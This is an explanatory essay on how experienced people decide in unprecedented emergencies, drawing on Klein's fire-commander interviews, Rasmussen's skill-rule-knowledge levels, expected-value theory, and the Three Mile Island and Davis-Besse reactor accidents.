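# How human experts decide in unprecedented emergencies and crises

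## What makes an emergency unprecedented

Many people who make urgent, life-or-death decisions at work, such as firefighters, pilots, anaesthetists, reactor operators and military officers, have seen a good number of emergencies and practised for more. They usually recognise what kind of emergency they are facing, and a response comes to mind along with the recognition. Occasionally this fails. A situation is novel when the decision maker has no stored pattern that supplies both a correct diagnosis and a workable response.

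Unprecedented emergencies are rare. In the presentation *Catastrophic Disasters* (2012), Howitt, a Harvard specialist in crisis leadership, estimated that routine emergencies make up at least 98% of response organisations' work, but gave no count to support the figure. Howitt also treated novelty as relative to the people responding, so an event can be new to one town's fire service but familiar to the rest of the world.

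### Degrees of novelty

Emergencies can be new to different degrees, as three examples on an imaginary car ferry show. The first is a known event in unexpected circumstances. The crew has drilled many times for a fire in the engine room, but this one breaks out while the ship is turning in a narrow harbour in fog. The second is a combination of two faults that the crew knows but has never faced together. Fuel vapour is leaking, for which the written remedy is to open the vents, and a lorry is smouldering, for which the remedy is to shut them. The third is an event nobody had planned for. The ferry's wheel stops working, and the radio traffic shows that every ship in the strait lost its steering within the same minute.

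Researchers classify novel emergencies in slightly different ways. Howitt and Herman Leonard, whose work LoBianco described in a 2025 article for Harvard's Center for Public Leadership, name three sources of novelty: extreme scale, an event without precedent, and several emergencies at once. *Leadership in Routine Emergencies and Crises* (Howitt, Leonard and Giles, 2017) places emergencies on a spectrum of increasing novelty, which fits the ferry case better than a sharp division would. The sociologist Ron Westrum sorts threats by how well an organisation can prepare for them. Regular threats recur often enough for a standard response. Irregular threats are too numerous and varied for one, so responders have to improvise. "Unexampled events" lie entirely outside the responders' collective experience.

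In *Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA*, a personal essay, the risk analyst Woody Epstein also counts as unexampled an event that analysts imagined but judged too improbable to deserve attention. He argues that at a very safe plant, the first sign of trouble is more likely to be the start of something for which no procedure exists, because good maintenance and training have removed the ordinary failures and left mostly rare ones. He takes the idea from a colleague's observation that seldom-used parts of well-tested software fail more often than the rest. Epstein believes the analogy between software and nuclear plants holds, but he does not test it.

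In *Human capability to cope with unexpected events*, a review for the Swedish nuclear regulator, Paries and Somvang (2017) conclude that disruption depends far more on the lack of anticipation than on the severity of the threat. They cite a 2005 NASA report on aviation, which used voluntary reports to a US safety database. Flight crews had handled over 86% of "textbook" emergencies (those with a checklist) well, but only about 7% of the others. These figures are weak support for so strong a conclusion, because pilots chose which events to report and emergencies without a checklist may also have been harder. Still, reporting habits alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

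### The range of responses

A ferry captain in any of these positions can respond in several ways, and may go through more than one in a few minutes. She may recognise the situation as a type she knows and act on the first workable option that comes to mind. *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993) calls this a recognition-primed decision, a pattern Gary Klein found when he studied fire commanders. She may also use mental simulation, imagining step by step how the situation arose or how an action would play out. Experienced people do this to check an option they already have, but when nothing looks familiar, they may need it to find one.

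An expert may also force-fit, keeping a familiar explanation or plan although the evidence no longer supports it. This is hard to notice because, as Howitt points out, people can easily explain away signs that conflict with their current understanding. She may freeze and do nothing while the time for action runs out. She may follow a written procedure, which spares her much of the thinking if its writers foresaw her case but can mislead her if they did not. Or she may improvise a response that nobody has practised, using whatever people and equipment she has.

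Acting in order to learn is close to improvising. In the opening chapter of Klein and colleagues' book, Judith Orasanu and Terry Connolly give the example of physicians who prescribe a drug both to treat a patient and to test a diagnosis. If the patient improves, the infection was probably disease X; if not, the physician moves to the drug for disease Y. This approach works best when results follow soon after actions. When results come late or have several possible causes, the physician, or the captain, may draw the wrong lesson.

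### Expected-value choice

Economists and statisticians developed a different account of how to decide. In an expected-value choice, a person lists the options, weights each possible outcome of an option by its probability and value, and takes the option with the highest total:

expected value = (probability × value of outcome 1) + (probability × value of outcome 2) + …

Suppose the captain has a fire below deck and heavy seas outside. If she puts the passengers into the boats, there is an 80% chance that all survive and a 20% chance that two drown, an expected loss of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 lives. If she keeps them on board while the crew fights the fire, there is a 95% chance that nobody dies and a 5% chance that the fire spreads and kills twenty, an expected loss of 0.05 × 20 = 1 life. She should therefore order the boats. But if the chance of the fire spreading is below 2%, she should keep everyone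 on board. At 1%, for example, the expected loss on board is 0.2 lives. The more general theory can use subjective probabilities (the decision maker's own degrees of belief) instead of measured frequencies, and it replaces the count of lives with "utilities", which express how much each outcome matters to her.

Calculating the expected value of each option takes a minute on paper, but it requires a list of options, a probability and a value for every outcome, and time. An emergency can deprive a captain of any of these.

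Orasanu and Connolly note that people in real settings often have to work out what is happening, devise possible responses, or even notice that they have a choice to make. In a novel situation, the best option may be one that no one has thought of yet.

Probabilities usually come from records of similar events, and by definition a novel event has few or none. The captain could still state a degree of belief, but she would have little evidence for whether 1% or 5% was nearer the truth, and in the example her choice depends on the difference. Her own actions also change the odds. Lee Roy Beach and Raanan Lipshitz, in another chapter of Klein and colleagues' book, discuss the statistician Glenn Shafer's objection that a gambler places a bet and waits, whereas most people who make decisions keep influencing events afterwards.

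Values also shift during an emergency. In one of Orasanu and Connolly's scenarios, a commander tries to put out a fire in an apartment building, then switches to searching for residents once the fire has spread. Beach and Lipshitz cite simulations and laboratory experiments in which simpler methods did about as well as the full calculation, and sometimes better when time was short.

People also dispute whether expected value should guide a decision that a person will make only once. An expected value is a long-run average, and the captain will never lose 0.4 of a life. In an experiment by Keren and Wagenaar, which Beach and Lipshitz report, people chose between $100 with 99% certainty (expected value $99) and $250 with 50% certainty (expected value $125). Across the conditions of the study, 71% chose the gamble with the higher expected value when they would play it ten times, but only about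 57% when they would play it once. Beach and Lipshitz doubt that it is irrational to treat a single gamble differently, though people's choices in the experiment cannot settle whether it is. A defender of the calculation can reply that people make many one-off decisions over a working life, and that the average still matters across them.

Beach and Lipshitz also compare the theory with a real decision. On 21 February 1973, a Libyan airliner bound for Cairo strayed over the Sinai peninsula, which Israel then occupied. Israeli intelligence had warned of a plan to hijack an aircraft and blow it up over a city. The fighter pilots sent to intercept the plane could not reach it by radio and saw that all its window shades were down. The airliner lowered its landing gear near an Israeli air base, then turned away and flew on after warning shots. General Motti Hod of the Israeli Air Force, with his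 superior's agreement, ordered the fighters to force it down. It crashed on landing, and more than 100 of the 113 people on board died.

Hod described reading one sign after another until uncertainty "gradually transformed to a certainty" that the crew would do anything to avoid landing. He did not describe weighing the probability and consequences of each possibility, an innocent plane or a flying bomb, as an analyst might. The flight recorder later showed that the pilot thought he was near Cairo and mistook the fighters for Egyptian ones. The case supports Beach and Lipshitz on how people decide, but not the view that they decide better without such weighing. An officer who had kept even a modest probability on a lost airliner would have had a reason to hold fire.

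### Skills, rules and knowledge

Jens Rasmussen approached the problem from engineering. He worked at a Danish atomic-energy laboratory and, according to Surfing Complexity's *From Rasmussen to Moylan* (2026), had designed a reactor control room and studied how technicians traced faults in electronic circuits. In *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983), he distinguished three levels at which people control what they do.

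Skill-based behaviour runs without conscious attention, as when a practised cyclist keeps her balance but could not explain how. In rule-based behaviour, a person matches a familiar situation to a stored rule learned from experience, a colleague or a manual, and can usually report the rule afterwards. Knowledge-based behaviour begins when no rule is available. The person has to state the goal explicitly, consider different plans and test them by physical trial and error or on a mental model of the system. The levels interact. For example, someone reasoning about a strange fault still turns the valves by skill.

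At each level, an operator reads the same instrument differently. A needle can be a signal, which the operator tracks by hand without interpreting it. It can be a sign that triggers a rule, such as opening a valve when the reading passes a certain line. Or it can be a symbol, evidence about what is physically happening inside the pipes. Signs are efficient, but they cannot help anyone predict how a plant will respond to an unfamiliar disturbance. Rasmussen thought the shift from signs to symbols was difficult, and quoted operators from the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island who kept looking for the right procedure when nobody had written one.

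A novel situation therefore calls for knowledge-based behaviour, the slowest and most tiring of the three, when time is shortest. According to Paries and Somvang, people save mental effort by staying at the lowest level that still seems to work. They add that the more people practise set responses to anticipated situations, the more an unanticipated situation may unsettle them.

### Decision research outside the laboratory

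Naturalistic decision making is the study of how experienced people make decisions in real, changing and often dangerous settings. In 1985 the US Army Research Institute began a programme to make decision research more useful to practitioners. The institute sponsored a workshop in Dayton, Ohio, on 25–27 September 1989. Klein's company organised it, and more than thirty researchers from the military, NASA, private firms and universities attended. The workshop led to Klein and colleagues' 1993 book.

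The founders complained that laboratory research overrepresented college students doing unfamiliar tasks for small stakes. Orasanu and Connolly listed eight features that such tasks tend to lack: ill-structured problems, uncertain and changing conditions, unclear or competing goals, repeated rounds of action and feedback, time pressure, high stakes, several people involved, and the norms of an organisation. Leaving these features out can change the result. In one study they cite, judges and parole officers recommended different sentences in a laboratory simulation than in court.

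The laboratory tradition also had a serious point, however, because studies of clinical psychologists, college admissions officers and economic forecasters had found that expertise gave little advantage. Yet experienced neonatal nurses could recognise life-threatening infections 24 to 48 hours before laboratory tests confirmed them. Daniel Kahneman, a leading researcher on biased judgment, and Klein examined the disagreement in *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009) and concluded that the likely quality of an intuition depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had the opportunity to learn its regularities. In a novel situation, people have had no opportunity to learn whatever is new, so a strong feeling of knowing what to do is poor evidence that they are right.

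Evidence about what people do in these situations comes from four kinds of sources. In retrospective interviews, researchers take someone through an incident several times and ask what she noticed and considered. Hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as more foreseeable than it was, may distort her answers. In simulators, researchers stage the same failure for many crews and compare what each one does, though nobody's life is in danger. Accident investigators reconstruct events from recorders, logs, wreckage and testimony, mostly for cases that ended badly. Archives of minutes, recordings and letters preserve what political and military leaders said before they knew the outcome, but only what someone chose to record.

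There is more evidence on foreseen emergencies than on novel ones. *Cognitive Basis for Human Reliability Analysis*, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2016, reviewed thousands of papers from laboratories, simulators and the field. The review began with research on experienced crews trained to work from operating procedures.

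## Fire commanders, and the one fire they had no pattern for

The idea of the recognition-primed decision came out of a failed prediction. In 1985 Gary Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco interviewed fire officers for the US Army, which wanted to know how experienced people decide under extreme time pressure. The researchers expected commanders in a hurry to compare two options instead of a full list, and thought this a radical hypothesis. Their paper *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988) reported that the officers usually considered only one option.

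### How the researchers counted decisions

The 26 officers came from seven fire departments and had served for an average of 23 years, and all for at least 12. The researchers collected the officers' accounts of 32 incidents that had tested them as commanders (29 fires, two rescues and a gas leak), although three of the fires were stages of a single blaze at an oil pumping station.

Most interviews took about two hours. The officer first told the whole story without interruption. The interviewers then put the events on a timeline and went back through them.

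The researchers defined a decision point as any moment when the officer could have acted differently. Officers often saw no alternative to what they had done, so the interviewers asked what a foolish novice might have tried, and sometimes suggested an answer themselves. The researchers identified 156 decision points, about five per incident. By the officers' estimates, 78% of these decisions took less than a minute.

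The researchers then sorted the decision points by how the officer had arrived at an action. In a prototype match, the officer recognised the situation as typical, and a typical response came to mind. A prototype is a general pattern that forms as many similar fires merge in memory. After hundreds of house fires, for example, an officer has a sense of the usual layouts and ways to attack. In a deliberated decision, the officer consciously compared options, usually on a single point such as speed or safety. One chief had to get a firefighter into an attic after the stairs had burned away, and chose a hand ladder rather than the remaining side rails because it was safer. In a constructed decision, the officer faced something unfamiliar and had to devise a response.

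| How the officer decided | Pumping station fire | All other incidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype match | 10 | 117 | 127 |
| Deliberated | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Constructed | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Total | 22 | 134 | 156 |

In three of the prototype matches, an officer remembered one particular earlier event. In one, a commander noticed a billboard near the roof of a burning apartment building, recalled another billboard that had collapsed, and moved the crowd back.

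Overall, officers matched a prototype at 81% of the decision points and compared options at 12%. These percentages depend heavily on what counts as a decision point. A moment that the officer never experienced as a choice will nearly always count as a prototype match, and Klein and colleagues acknowledge that many of the moments were routine. The 81% therefore covers the easy parts of a difficult incident as well as the hard ones, and is a poor guide to how officers handled the hardest.

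### A week at the pumping station

The pumping station stood in open country and sent oil and gas to towns across the American Midwest. On Christmas Eve, with a wind chill of −40 degrees, one of its storage tanks ruptured and the oil caught fire, sending up flames more than 50 feet high. Burning oil ran across a highway and engulfed another tank, number 91, which held 96,000 barrels. The field had about 20 tanks, and a large chemical plant stood nearby. The site had no water and very little foam, which firefighters need to smother burning oil.

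Crews arrived from six small towns. Nobody was clearly in charge, and most of the firefighters wore masks against the cold, which made it hard to tell who was giving orders. One captain remembered "blank stares", even from some of the most able men.

The officers did limit the danger. One officer, whom the researchers call Captain F, evacuated nearby residents because he reasoned that if one tank had ruptured, another could. When volunteers found oil creeping along a ditch towards the chemical plant, the oil was 30 feet short of a railway line, and he ordered a truckload of salt and gravel to block it.

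They had much more trouble putting the fire out. Firefighters normally attack the seat of a fire, but the officers had far too little foam for that. They agreed to let the first tanks burn and to tackle the fire around the rim of tank 91 before that tank ruptured too. The wind broke up the foam. The next day, local machine shops made steel pipes that hooked over the edge of the tank, but the heat burned the foam off. More foam arrived from several suppliers, but some kinds did not work together.

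About 50 people attended the planning meetings, some of them drifting in and out. The fire chiefs and the pipeline company each expected the other to have a disaster plan. "Our heads were like stone," one commander said. Eventually the company called in specialists from the south, who had experience with such fires and saw at once what to do. The fire still took a week in all to contain.

Only 10 of the 22 decisions at this fire (45%) were prototype matches, compared with 117 of 134 (87%) at the other incidents. Nine of the 22 took longer than five minutes, which no decision did at any other incident. Klein and colleagues write that the crews reached roughly 59% of the pumping station decisions by deliberation, but their table lists only eight deliberated decisions (36%), and adding the four constructed ones brings the share to only 55%. The table's rows and columns add up, so it is more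 reliable than the text.

Novelty is probably not the only reason for the contrast. The crews did almost all their deliberating in groups, and people who have to agree on a plan must state their options aloud, even if each has a favourite. The crews also had more time than officers at a house fire. All 22 decisions come from two officers' accounts of one fire, so they are not independent pieces of evidence.

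*A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)*, from Klein's company ShadowBox Training, leaves the fire out of its count as atypical and "not overly relevant" to training people for high-stakes decisions. That may be reasonable for clients who mostly face familiar emergencies, but it removes the only case in the study that was new to everyone who first responded. The primer also claims that most of the decisions made without recognition came from this fire, but the table shows 12 of 29. The other 17 arose in incidents that the officers could otherwise handle from experience, which suggests that unfamiliar moments also occur in fairly ordinary fires.

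Deliberation helped the crews protect the town and avoid serious injuries, but it did not put out the fire at the pumping station. The specialists who put it out succeeded largely because they knew that type of fire. Howitt observed that whether an emergency is novel depends on who is responding. Sending for someone who has seen the problem before is a good strategy if such a person exists and can arrive in time.

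Captain F had one relevant memory. Years earlier he had climbed a ladder beside a burning oil tank and put out a rim fire with foam. The officers discussed doing the same at tank 91 and decided against it, because the tank might rupture beneath the men. A team from an oil company later climbed it and failed, and the specialists then succeeded. The specialists had much more foam and water, so their success does not prove that the captains had been too cautious.

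### The house that was too hot and too quiet

In another incident, a captain led his crew into a smoking two-and-a-half-storey house. They sprayed water on flames in a back room, but the fire did not respond as it should have. The captain, who usually left the ear flaps of his mask open, noticed that the house was unusually hot and quiet. He had no idea what was wrong, but he ordered everyone out. Soon afterwards, the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement, directly below them.

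The captain attributed his decision to a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues suggest instead that he was alarmed, before he could explain why, because the heat, the noise and the effect of water did not match each other as they would in a typical house fire.

He could therefore tell from experience that something was wrong, but not what it was. That was enough because leaving the building would work under almost any explanation. The officers at the pumping station could not simply leave, because the fire might have reached the town, and a pilot in mid-air cannot leave either.

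The researchers counted this decision, along with two others that began with a mismatch, as prototype matches. So the category includes some cases where the prototype helped because it did not fit.

This case doesn't show that such alarms are usually right. An officer who felt uneasy, pulled the crew out and then watched the fire burn normally would have had little to tell an interviewer, and one who felt nothing and stayed might not have survived to be in the study. The details are also uncertain, because the captain described the incident ten years after it happened and the report contains two versions. In the summary, the floor falls within a minute after the crew has left. In the longer account, the captain is still inside when it falls, because his men think a colleague is missing, and he escapes through a window.

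### Three versions of the recognition-primed decision

Klein drew on these interviews and later studies to develop a model that describes three increasingly difficult cases. He set them out for the US Army in *Making Decisions in Natural Environments* (1997).

The first is a simple match. The decision maker recognises the situation as typical, so she knows which cues matter, what to expect next, which goals are reasonable and what people usually do, and she does that. Klein (1995), in *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting*, recalls a firefighter who insisted he never made decisions. Klein asked why he had taken his hose into a burning house instead of spraying from outside. The firefighter said he obviously had to go in, because water from outside would have driven the fire deeper into the building. He had taken account of the type of fire, the structure and the distance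 to other houses without noticing that he was making a choice.

The second version adds diagnosis. It applies when the situation is unclear from the start or when something unexpected happens. The decision maker builds a story to explain the evidence. If there are several possible explanations, she may build a story for each and judge which is the most plausible. Once the story makes the situation recognisable, she takes a typical action, as before. Klein and others later expanded the diagnosis step into data-frame theory, which describes how people question and replace an explanation.

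In one apartment building fire, for example, the commander saw no smoke at the front but found flames in the basement laundry chute. He sent a hose to the second floor to hit the fire from above. Then he learned that it had already passed the third floor, and saw smoke coming from the eaves at the front. He pictured how the fire must have climbed the chute, met the fourth-floor ceiling and spread along the corridor. He then changed his goal from putting out the fire to getting people out, and called for more crews.

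The claim that experts rarely compare options is about actions. In this second version of the model, a person may well compare explanations of the situation, and in a novel emergency that comparison could matter more.

In the third version, the decision maker also evaluates a typical action by mental simulation, imagining herself carrying it out. If it works, she goes ahead. If she finds a flaw, she tries to fix it, and if she can't, she moves on to the next most typical action. She never compares two actions. The leader of one rescue squad arrived at a car that had rolled over with the driver trapped and unconscious inside. His colleagues were shouting for the hydraulic cutters, the standard tool. He noticed that the roof supports had already broken, and imagined pushing the roof off and sliding the driver out. He imagined it a second time, then had his crew do it, and it worked.

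Klein argues that this method can produce a better plan than comparing options, because the decision maker improves an idea instead of just ranking it. It also leaves her ready to act at any moment, since she always has a best option so far.

All three versions rely on stored patterns. In the second, the story has to end in a situation she recognises. In the third, an action has to come to mind before she can imagine doing it. Klein and colleagues wrote that a good model must explain how people create new options, but their model mostly explains how people retrieve and adjust old ones. So it is least informative about constructed decisions, which matter most when no stored pattern fits the situation.

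### The limits of mental simulation

One of the best examples of a constructed decision also shows how mental simulation can fail. A woman had jumped from a highway overpass and was dangling, semi-conscious and face down, from the metal supports of a sign while two firefighters held her arms and legs. Their commander first thought of the standard rescue harness, which fastens from the front. He imagined turning her over to attach it and saw that she or his crew could fall. Attaching it from behind would strain her back. He then considered a different strap, but it had the same problem, and he could not think of an adaptation simple enough to explain. Finally, he thought of the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which can fasten from behind. All of this took him less than a minute.

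The belt was made to fit over a firefighter's thick coat, and she was slender, so she slipped out of it and fell. A crew on a ladder below caught her. The commander had correctly imagined the strain on her back but had not thought about the size of her waist. He realised only later that a rope tied around her wrists would have been better. Firefighters no longer used rope much for rescues, and it had not come to mind.

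Klein later wrote that a mental simulation has at most three moving parts and six steps, according to an extract from his book that a reader posted on Bookmate. These limits are a rule of thumb, and an expert can probably fit more in by treating a familiar sequence as one step. People depend most on simulation when a problem is unfamiliar, but they then have fewer such sequences to use, so their simulations are likely to be cruder.

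The plans at the pumping station involved far more than three moving parts. To predict whether foam would put out tank 91, the officers had to allow for the wind, the heat of the rim, how fast water arrived, the mixture of foams, the cold and the condition of the tank. Several attempts failed because of one of these factors. That fits Klein's limit, though a written calculation might also have failed, because nobody there had reliable figures for most of them.

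Mental simulation can also protect a wrong belief. Klein searched a database of decisions for ones that had gone badly and found 25. The most common cause by far was lack of experience, and a smaller number resulted from a lack of timely information. In the rest, the decision maker had all the information but explained away each contrary clue. This force-fitting draws on the same skill at building stories that helped the commander with the laundry chute. Klein does not describe how anyone judged these decisions to be poor, so the sample can only suggest which causes matter. But if inexperience is the main cause, even veterans have reason to worry in a novel situation, because they have no experience with it.

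### Naval and army commanders

According to Klein, recognition accounted for between 50% and 95% of decisions in studies of tank platoon leaders, firefighters, design engineers and military planners.

Kaempf, Klein and colleagues studied real incidents aboard US Navy cruisers that defend a fleet against air attack. The commanding officer and the tactical action officer, who directs the ship's weapons, had to identify an approaching aircraft and decide how to respond. Klein reports that they compared options less than 5% of the time. In an earlier analysis, published in 1993, Kaempf and two co-authors found that when officers in such teams exchanged information to assess the situation, they matched features to past experience in 87% of cases and built a new story to explain events in 12%. When they selected an action, they recognised a tactic already supplied by the rules of engagement 94%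 of the time.

These figures suggest that the officers found it harder to identify the aircraft than to choose a response. The navy had written most of the responses in advance. Much of this was what Rasmussen called rule-based behaviour, which works only if the identification that triggers it is correct. General Hod, who ordered the interception of the Libyan airliner in 1973, also knew how to respond to a hostile plane, but he mistook the airliner for one.

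Lipshitz and Strauss (1997), in *Coping with Uncertainty*, studied what people do when they know they are unsure. They analysed 102 self-reports of decisions under uncertainty and found three kinds of doubt: not understanding the situation, lacking particular facts, and having options that seemed about equally good.

People dealt with these doubts in five ways. They reduced the uncertainty, for instance by collecting more information, or made a working assumption. They also weighed the pros and cons of the options, suppressed the doubt and carried on, or prepared for trouble to prevent it. *Coping with Uncertainty* reports that people mostly tried to reduce uncertainty when they did not understand the situation, made assumptions when facts were missing, and weighed pros and cons when options conflicted.

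The officers at the pumping station used several of these methods. One captain reduced his uncertainty by driving around tank 91 to see whether the ground would support a ladder truck. The officers assumed that the tank might rupture, because another had. Captain F forestalled the worst outcome by moving residents out before anyone knew whether the fire would reach them.

In a novel emergency, the main problem is usually that people do not understand the situation, and they usually try to find out more. That takes time, and the information may not exist. Forestalling can work without a diagnosis. Captain F did not need to know which tank would go next to get people away from all of them. Lipshitz and Strauss classified what people said they did and did not measure the results, so the self-reports cannot show which method works best.

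### How much the interviews can prove

The fire study relied on memory. Some incidents had happened only weeks earlier, but four were more than five years old. Psychologists have long disputed whether people can accurately report their own thinking, even right after an event. In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described experiments in which people seemed unaware of what had influenced them. An officer who compared two options in half a second might likewise not have noticed or remembered doing so.

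Klein and colleagues had several replies. They asked officers what they had seen, heard and thought at particular moments, rather than why they had acted as they did. They looked first for signs that officers had compared options, and turned to other explanations only when they found none. Officers kept insisting that they had not considered alternatives, even when the questions invited them to say they had. The researchers had expected to find comparison, so their result was not simply the one they wanted. Still, they did not claim to have proved the model, and described the interviews as a way of generating hypotheses.

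Nobody measured whether two people would have coded the same decision in the same way. Coding one incident took between three and seven hours, and the team decided that a formal check would take too long. Instead, another interviewer and the two lead researchers read and questioned each analysis. This would have caught careless mistakes, but people who develop a model together may come to share the same assumptions. The researchers also found some categories hard to tell apart, such as a prototype match and a rule that an officer applies with judgment. They report 16 comparisons of options in the discussion but 18 in the table.

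Studies that observe people directly avoid the problem of memory. Klein cites a 1990 study by Mosier, who watched videotapes of airline crews handling malfunctions in a realistic simulator. He also cites exercises with British Army officers and US Navy technicians. In all of these, he reports, people rarely compared options systematically. Klein wrote this summary to persuade the army of the value of his field, so it may not be the most critical reading of the evidence. But the pattern has appeared often enough, with different methods, that faulty memory alone is unlikely to explain it.

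The studies provide less evidence about whether the decisions were good. The fire researchers studied how officers decided and did not score the results, though they noticed some errors of judgment. An expert who quickly and confidently misread a situation could still count as an example of the model.

A chess experiment tested this more directly. Klein and his colleagues gave 16 skilled players four difficult positions each and recorded the first move each player mentioned. A panel of grandmasters had judged 20 of the 124 legal moves (16%) worth playing, and 41 of the 64 first moves (64%) were among them, far more than random choice would produce. This is good evidence that an expert's first idea tends to be sensible. But chess has fixed rules, and a player soon finds out whether a move was bad. Even a difficult position resembles thousands of others, so the experiment cannot show whether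 an expert's first idea would be sensible when the problem is a new kind.

### When to trust an intuition

In *Conditions for intuitive expertise*, Kahneman and Klein set out two conditions for skilled intuition: a predictable environment and a chance to learn its regularities. The local chiefs at the pumping station had only the first. Burning oil behaves in regular ways, even at that scale, but they had not been to such fires before and seen which methods worked, as the specialists from the south had.

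If an event has never happened to anyone, nobody has had that feedback, and a superficial resemblance to something familiar can produce the same confidence as a real match. Long service does not help a commander tell the two apart, and may make things worse if colleagues defer to her. ShadowBox Training recounts an exchange between two economists about a similar problem in ordinary life. Ken Binmore claimed that people's intuitions become more rational as they learn from their mistakes. Richard Thaler replied that this might work for buying milk, which people do every week, but that marriage and retirement provide too little feedback.

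The intuition that something is wrong may still deserve some trust in a new situation. The captain in the hot, quiet house had never learned what a hidden basement fire feels like from above. But he had been to many ordinary fires and had seen within seconds what water did to each, and this feedback had taught him what was normal. His alarm depended on that knowledge. If he had gone on to feel certain about where the fire was, he would have had much less reason to trust that feeling.

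It is harder to say what should replace intuition once a commander doubts it. Klein suggests that recognition suits experienced people who are short of time and face changing conditions and unclear goals. Comparing options makes more sense for novices with plenty of time, or for people who must justify a choice or settle a disagreement. An expert in a novel emergency fits part of each description, because she is short of time but knows as little about the problem as a novice. The pumping station crews had days to compare plans and send for help, but the captain in the house had perhaps a minute, which he used to get his men out.

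## Three Mile Island: holding on to a wrong diagnosis

The operators at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, thought they recognised their problem, whereas the officers at the pumping station knew they did not understand their fire. The operators kept to a mistaken explanation for more than two hours while the reactor lost its cooling water, and part of the core melted.

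At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the plant's second reactor was running at 97% power when a pump that helped supply water to its steam generators stopped. Problems with this water supply had already shut down the reactor twelve times, including three times on one day in December 1978, according to Lochbaum's *Nuclear Plant Accidents* (2016).

### The first minutes

The reactor had two loops of water. Water in the primary loop ran through the core under very high pressure, which kept it liquid. In the steam generators it passed its heat to the secondary loop, where water boiled into steam that drove the turbine. When the supply to the secondary loop (the feedwater) failed, the primary loop could not get rid of its heat, and its pressure rose.

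Hamilton (1980) gives the timings in *Managing Nuclear Reactor Accidents*. After four seconds, a relief valve opened to let steam out of the top of the pressuriser, a tank that regulates the pressure in the primary loop. After nine seconds, the reactor shut down automatically, though a core keeps giving off heat long after the chain reaction stops. After 13 seconds, the pressure had dropped far enough for the relief valve to close, but it stuck open.

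No instrument in the control room directly showed the operators the valve's position. The panel light for the valve went out, but that meant only that the electrical signal to open it had stopped.

The crew had a second fault to find. Emergency feedwater pumps had started automatically, but the valves in their pipes had been closed, probably since a test two days earlier, and maintenance tags may have hidden a warning light. The crew took about eight minutes to notice and open the valves. Hamilton thinks the closed valves did not make the accident much worse. But they gave the crew a real explanation for the disturbance while the leak went unnoticed.

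### Rising level, falling pressure

Water normally fills only part of the pressuriser, with a cushion of steam above it. Operators had learned never to let the tank "go solid", or fill completely, because without the cushion they could lose control of the pressure and damage the pipes. They also used the water level in the pressuriser to judge how much water was in the whole primary loop, because they had no gauge for the water around the core.

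A leak at the top of the pressuriser made that judgment wrong. As steam escaped, the pressure fell and water elsewhere in the loop began to boil. The steam bubbles pushed water into the pressuriser, so its level rose while the loop as a whole was emptying.

After two minutes, the low pressure automatically started the emergency pumps, which injected cold water into the reactor. By 4 minutes 40 seconds, the pressuriser was 90% full and the pressure was still falling. The operators turned off one emergency pump and throttled the other. They meant to stop the pressuriser from filling completely, but they had cut off most of the water that was replacing what leaked out.

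Hamilton reports that about 32,000 gallons spilled in the first 160 minutes, an average of 200 gallons a minute. That total is hard to reconcile with Lochbaum's figure of 700 gallons a minute for the leak. By either figure, far more water was leaving the loop than entering it.

### How the crew explained the warnings

Over the next two hours, the operators saw many signs that did not fit their explanation. Lochbaum lists them in order:

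| Time after the start | What the operators could see | What they made of it |
|---|---|---|
| 25, 40 and 80 minutes | High temperature in the pipe leading from the relief valve | The valve had opened briefly at the start |
| 32 minutes | Readings above 700°F, the top of the scale, for water leaving the core | The instruments had failed |
| 38 minutes | Pumps had been removing water from the bottom of the reactor building for nearly half an hour | They switched the pumps off without asking where the water came from |
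| 39 minutes | Rising neutron counts beside the reactor | They had no explanation |
| 45 minutes onwards | Rising radiation in water drawn from the primary loop | The instruments were too sensitive |
| 73 and 101 minutes | Erratic current and shaking in the main coolant pumps | They switched the pumps off to protect them |

Some of these explanations were reasonable. The relief valve had leaked slightly for some time before the accident, so the crew was used to a warm pipe, and the valve had just opened. That could explain a hot pipe at 25 minutes, but much less easily at 80 minutes. The crew may also have been right about the failed instruments at 32 minutes, because water still covered the core then, and water at that pressure boils well below 700°F.

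Stopping the main coolant pumps also made sense if the only concern was protecting the pumps. The operators expected water to keep circulating as hot water rose and cooler water sank, but steam in the pipes blocked the flow. Most of the damage to the core probably occurred after this.

The operators' failure to recognise what the water in the reactor building meant is much harder to excuse, because the water had to be coming from somewhere, whatever the pressuriser level meant. No single reading proved that the relief valve was open, but the hot pipe and the water together pointed strongly to a leak. The operators seem to have dealt with each sign separately, so they never had to explain them all at once.

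### Closing the valve

About 2 hours 20 minutes into the accident, Brian Mehler, a shift supervisor who had come in for the next shift, had the operators close a block valve in the same pipe as the relief valve. The leak stopped and the pressure began to rise.

The operators could have tried closing the block valve much earlier with little risk, because it was easy to reopen. They later opened and closed it repeatedly to control the pressure. Like the physicians who prescribe a drug partly to test a diagnosis, they would have learned something from the result.

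After the valve was closed, the crew still did not understand what had happened. More than four hours passed before the operators realised that they should not have cut the injection. They restarted a main coolant pump only after 16 hours.

### The same failure at Davis-Besse

Eighteen months earlier, on 24 September 1977, the crew at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had faced almost the same failure in a reactor also built by Babcock & Wilcox. There too, the feedwater failed, the relief valve stuck open and the pressuriser level rose as the pressure fell.

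Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor, recalls in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that his crew also cut the injection, and that all five licensed operators involved either took part in the decision or went along with it. An editor's note describes the first twenty minutes at the two plants as virtually identical. Then Derivan realised what was happening, and the crew isolated the leak. Even after the operators understood why the water level in the pressuriser was so high, they were reluctant to restart the injection, because they had been trained not to add water when the pressuriser was full.

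The plants were in very different conditions. According to the President's Commission that investigated Three Mile Island, Davis-Besse had been running at only 9% power. The heat a core gives off after shutdown depends largely on how much power it was producing before, so Derivan's crew had roughly a tenth as much heat to remove as the crew at Three Mile Island. Davis-Besse's steam generators also stood higher relative to the reactor, which helps water circulate without pumps.

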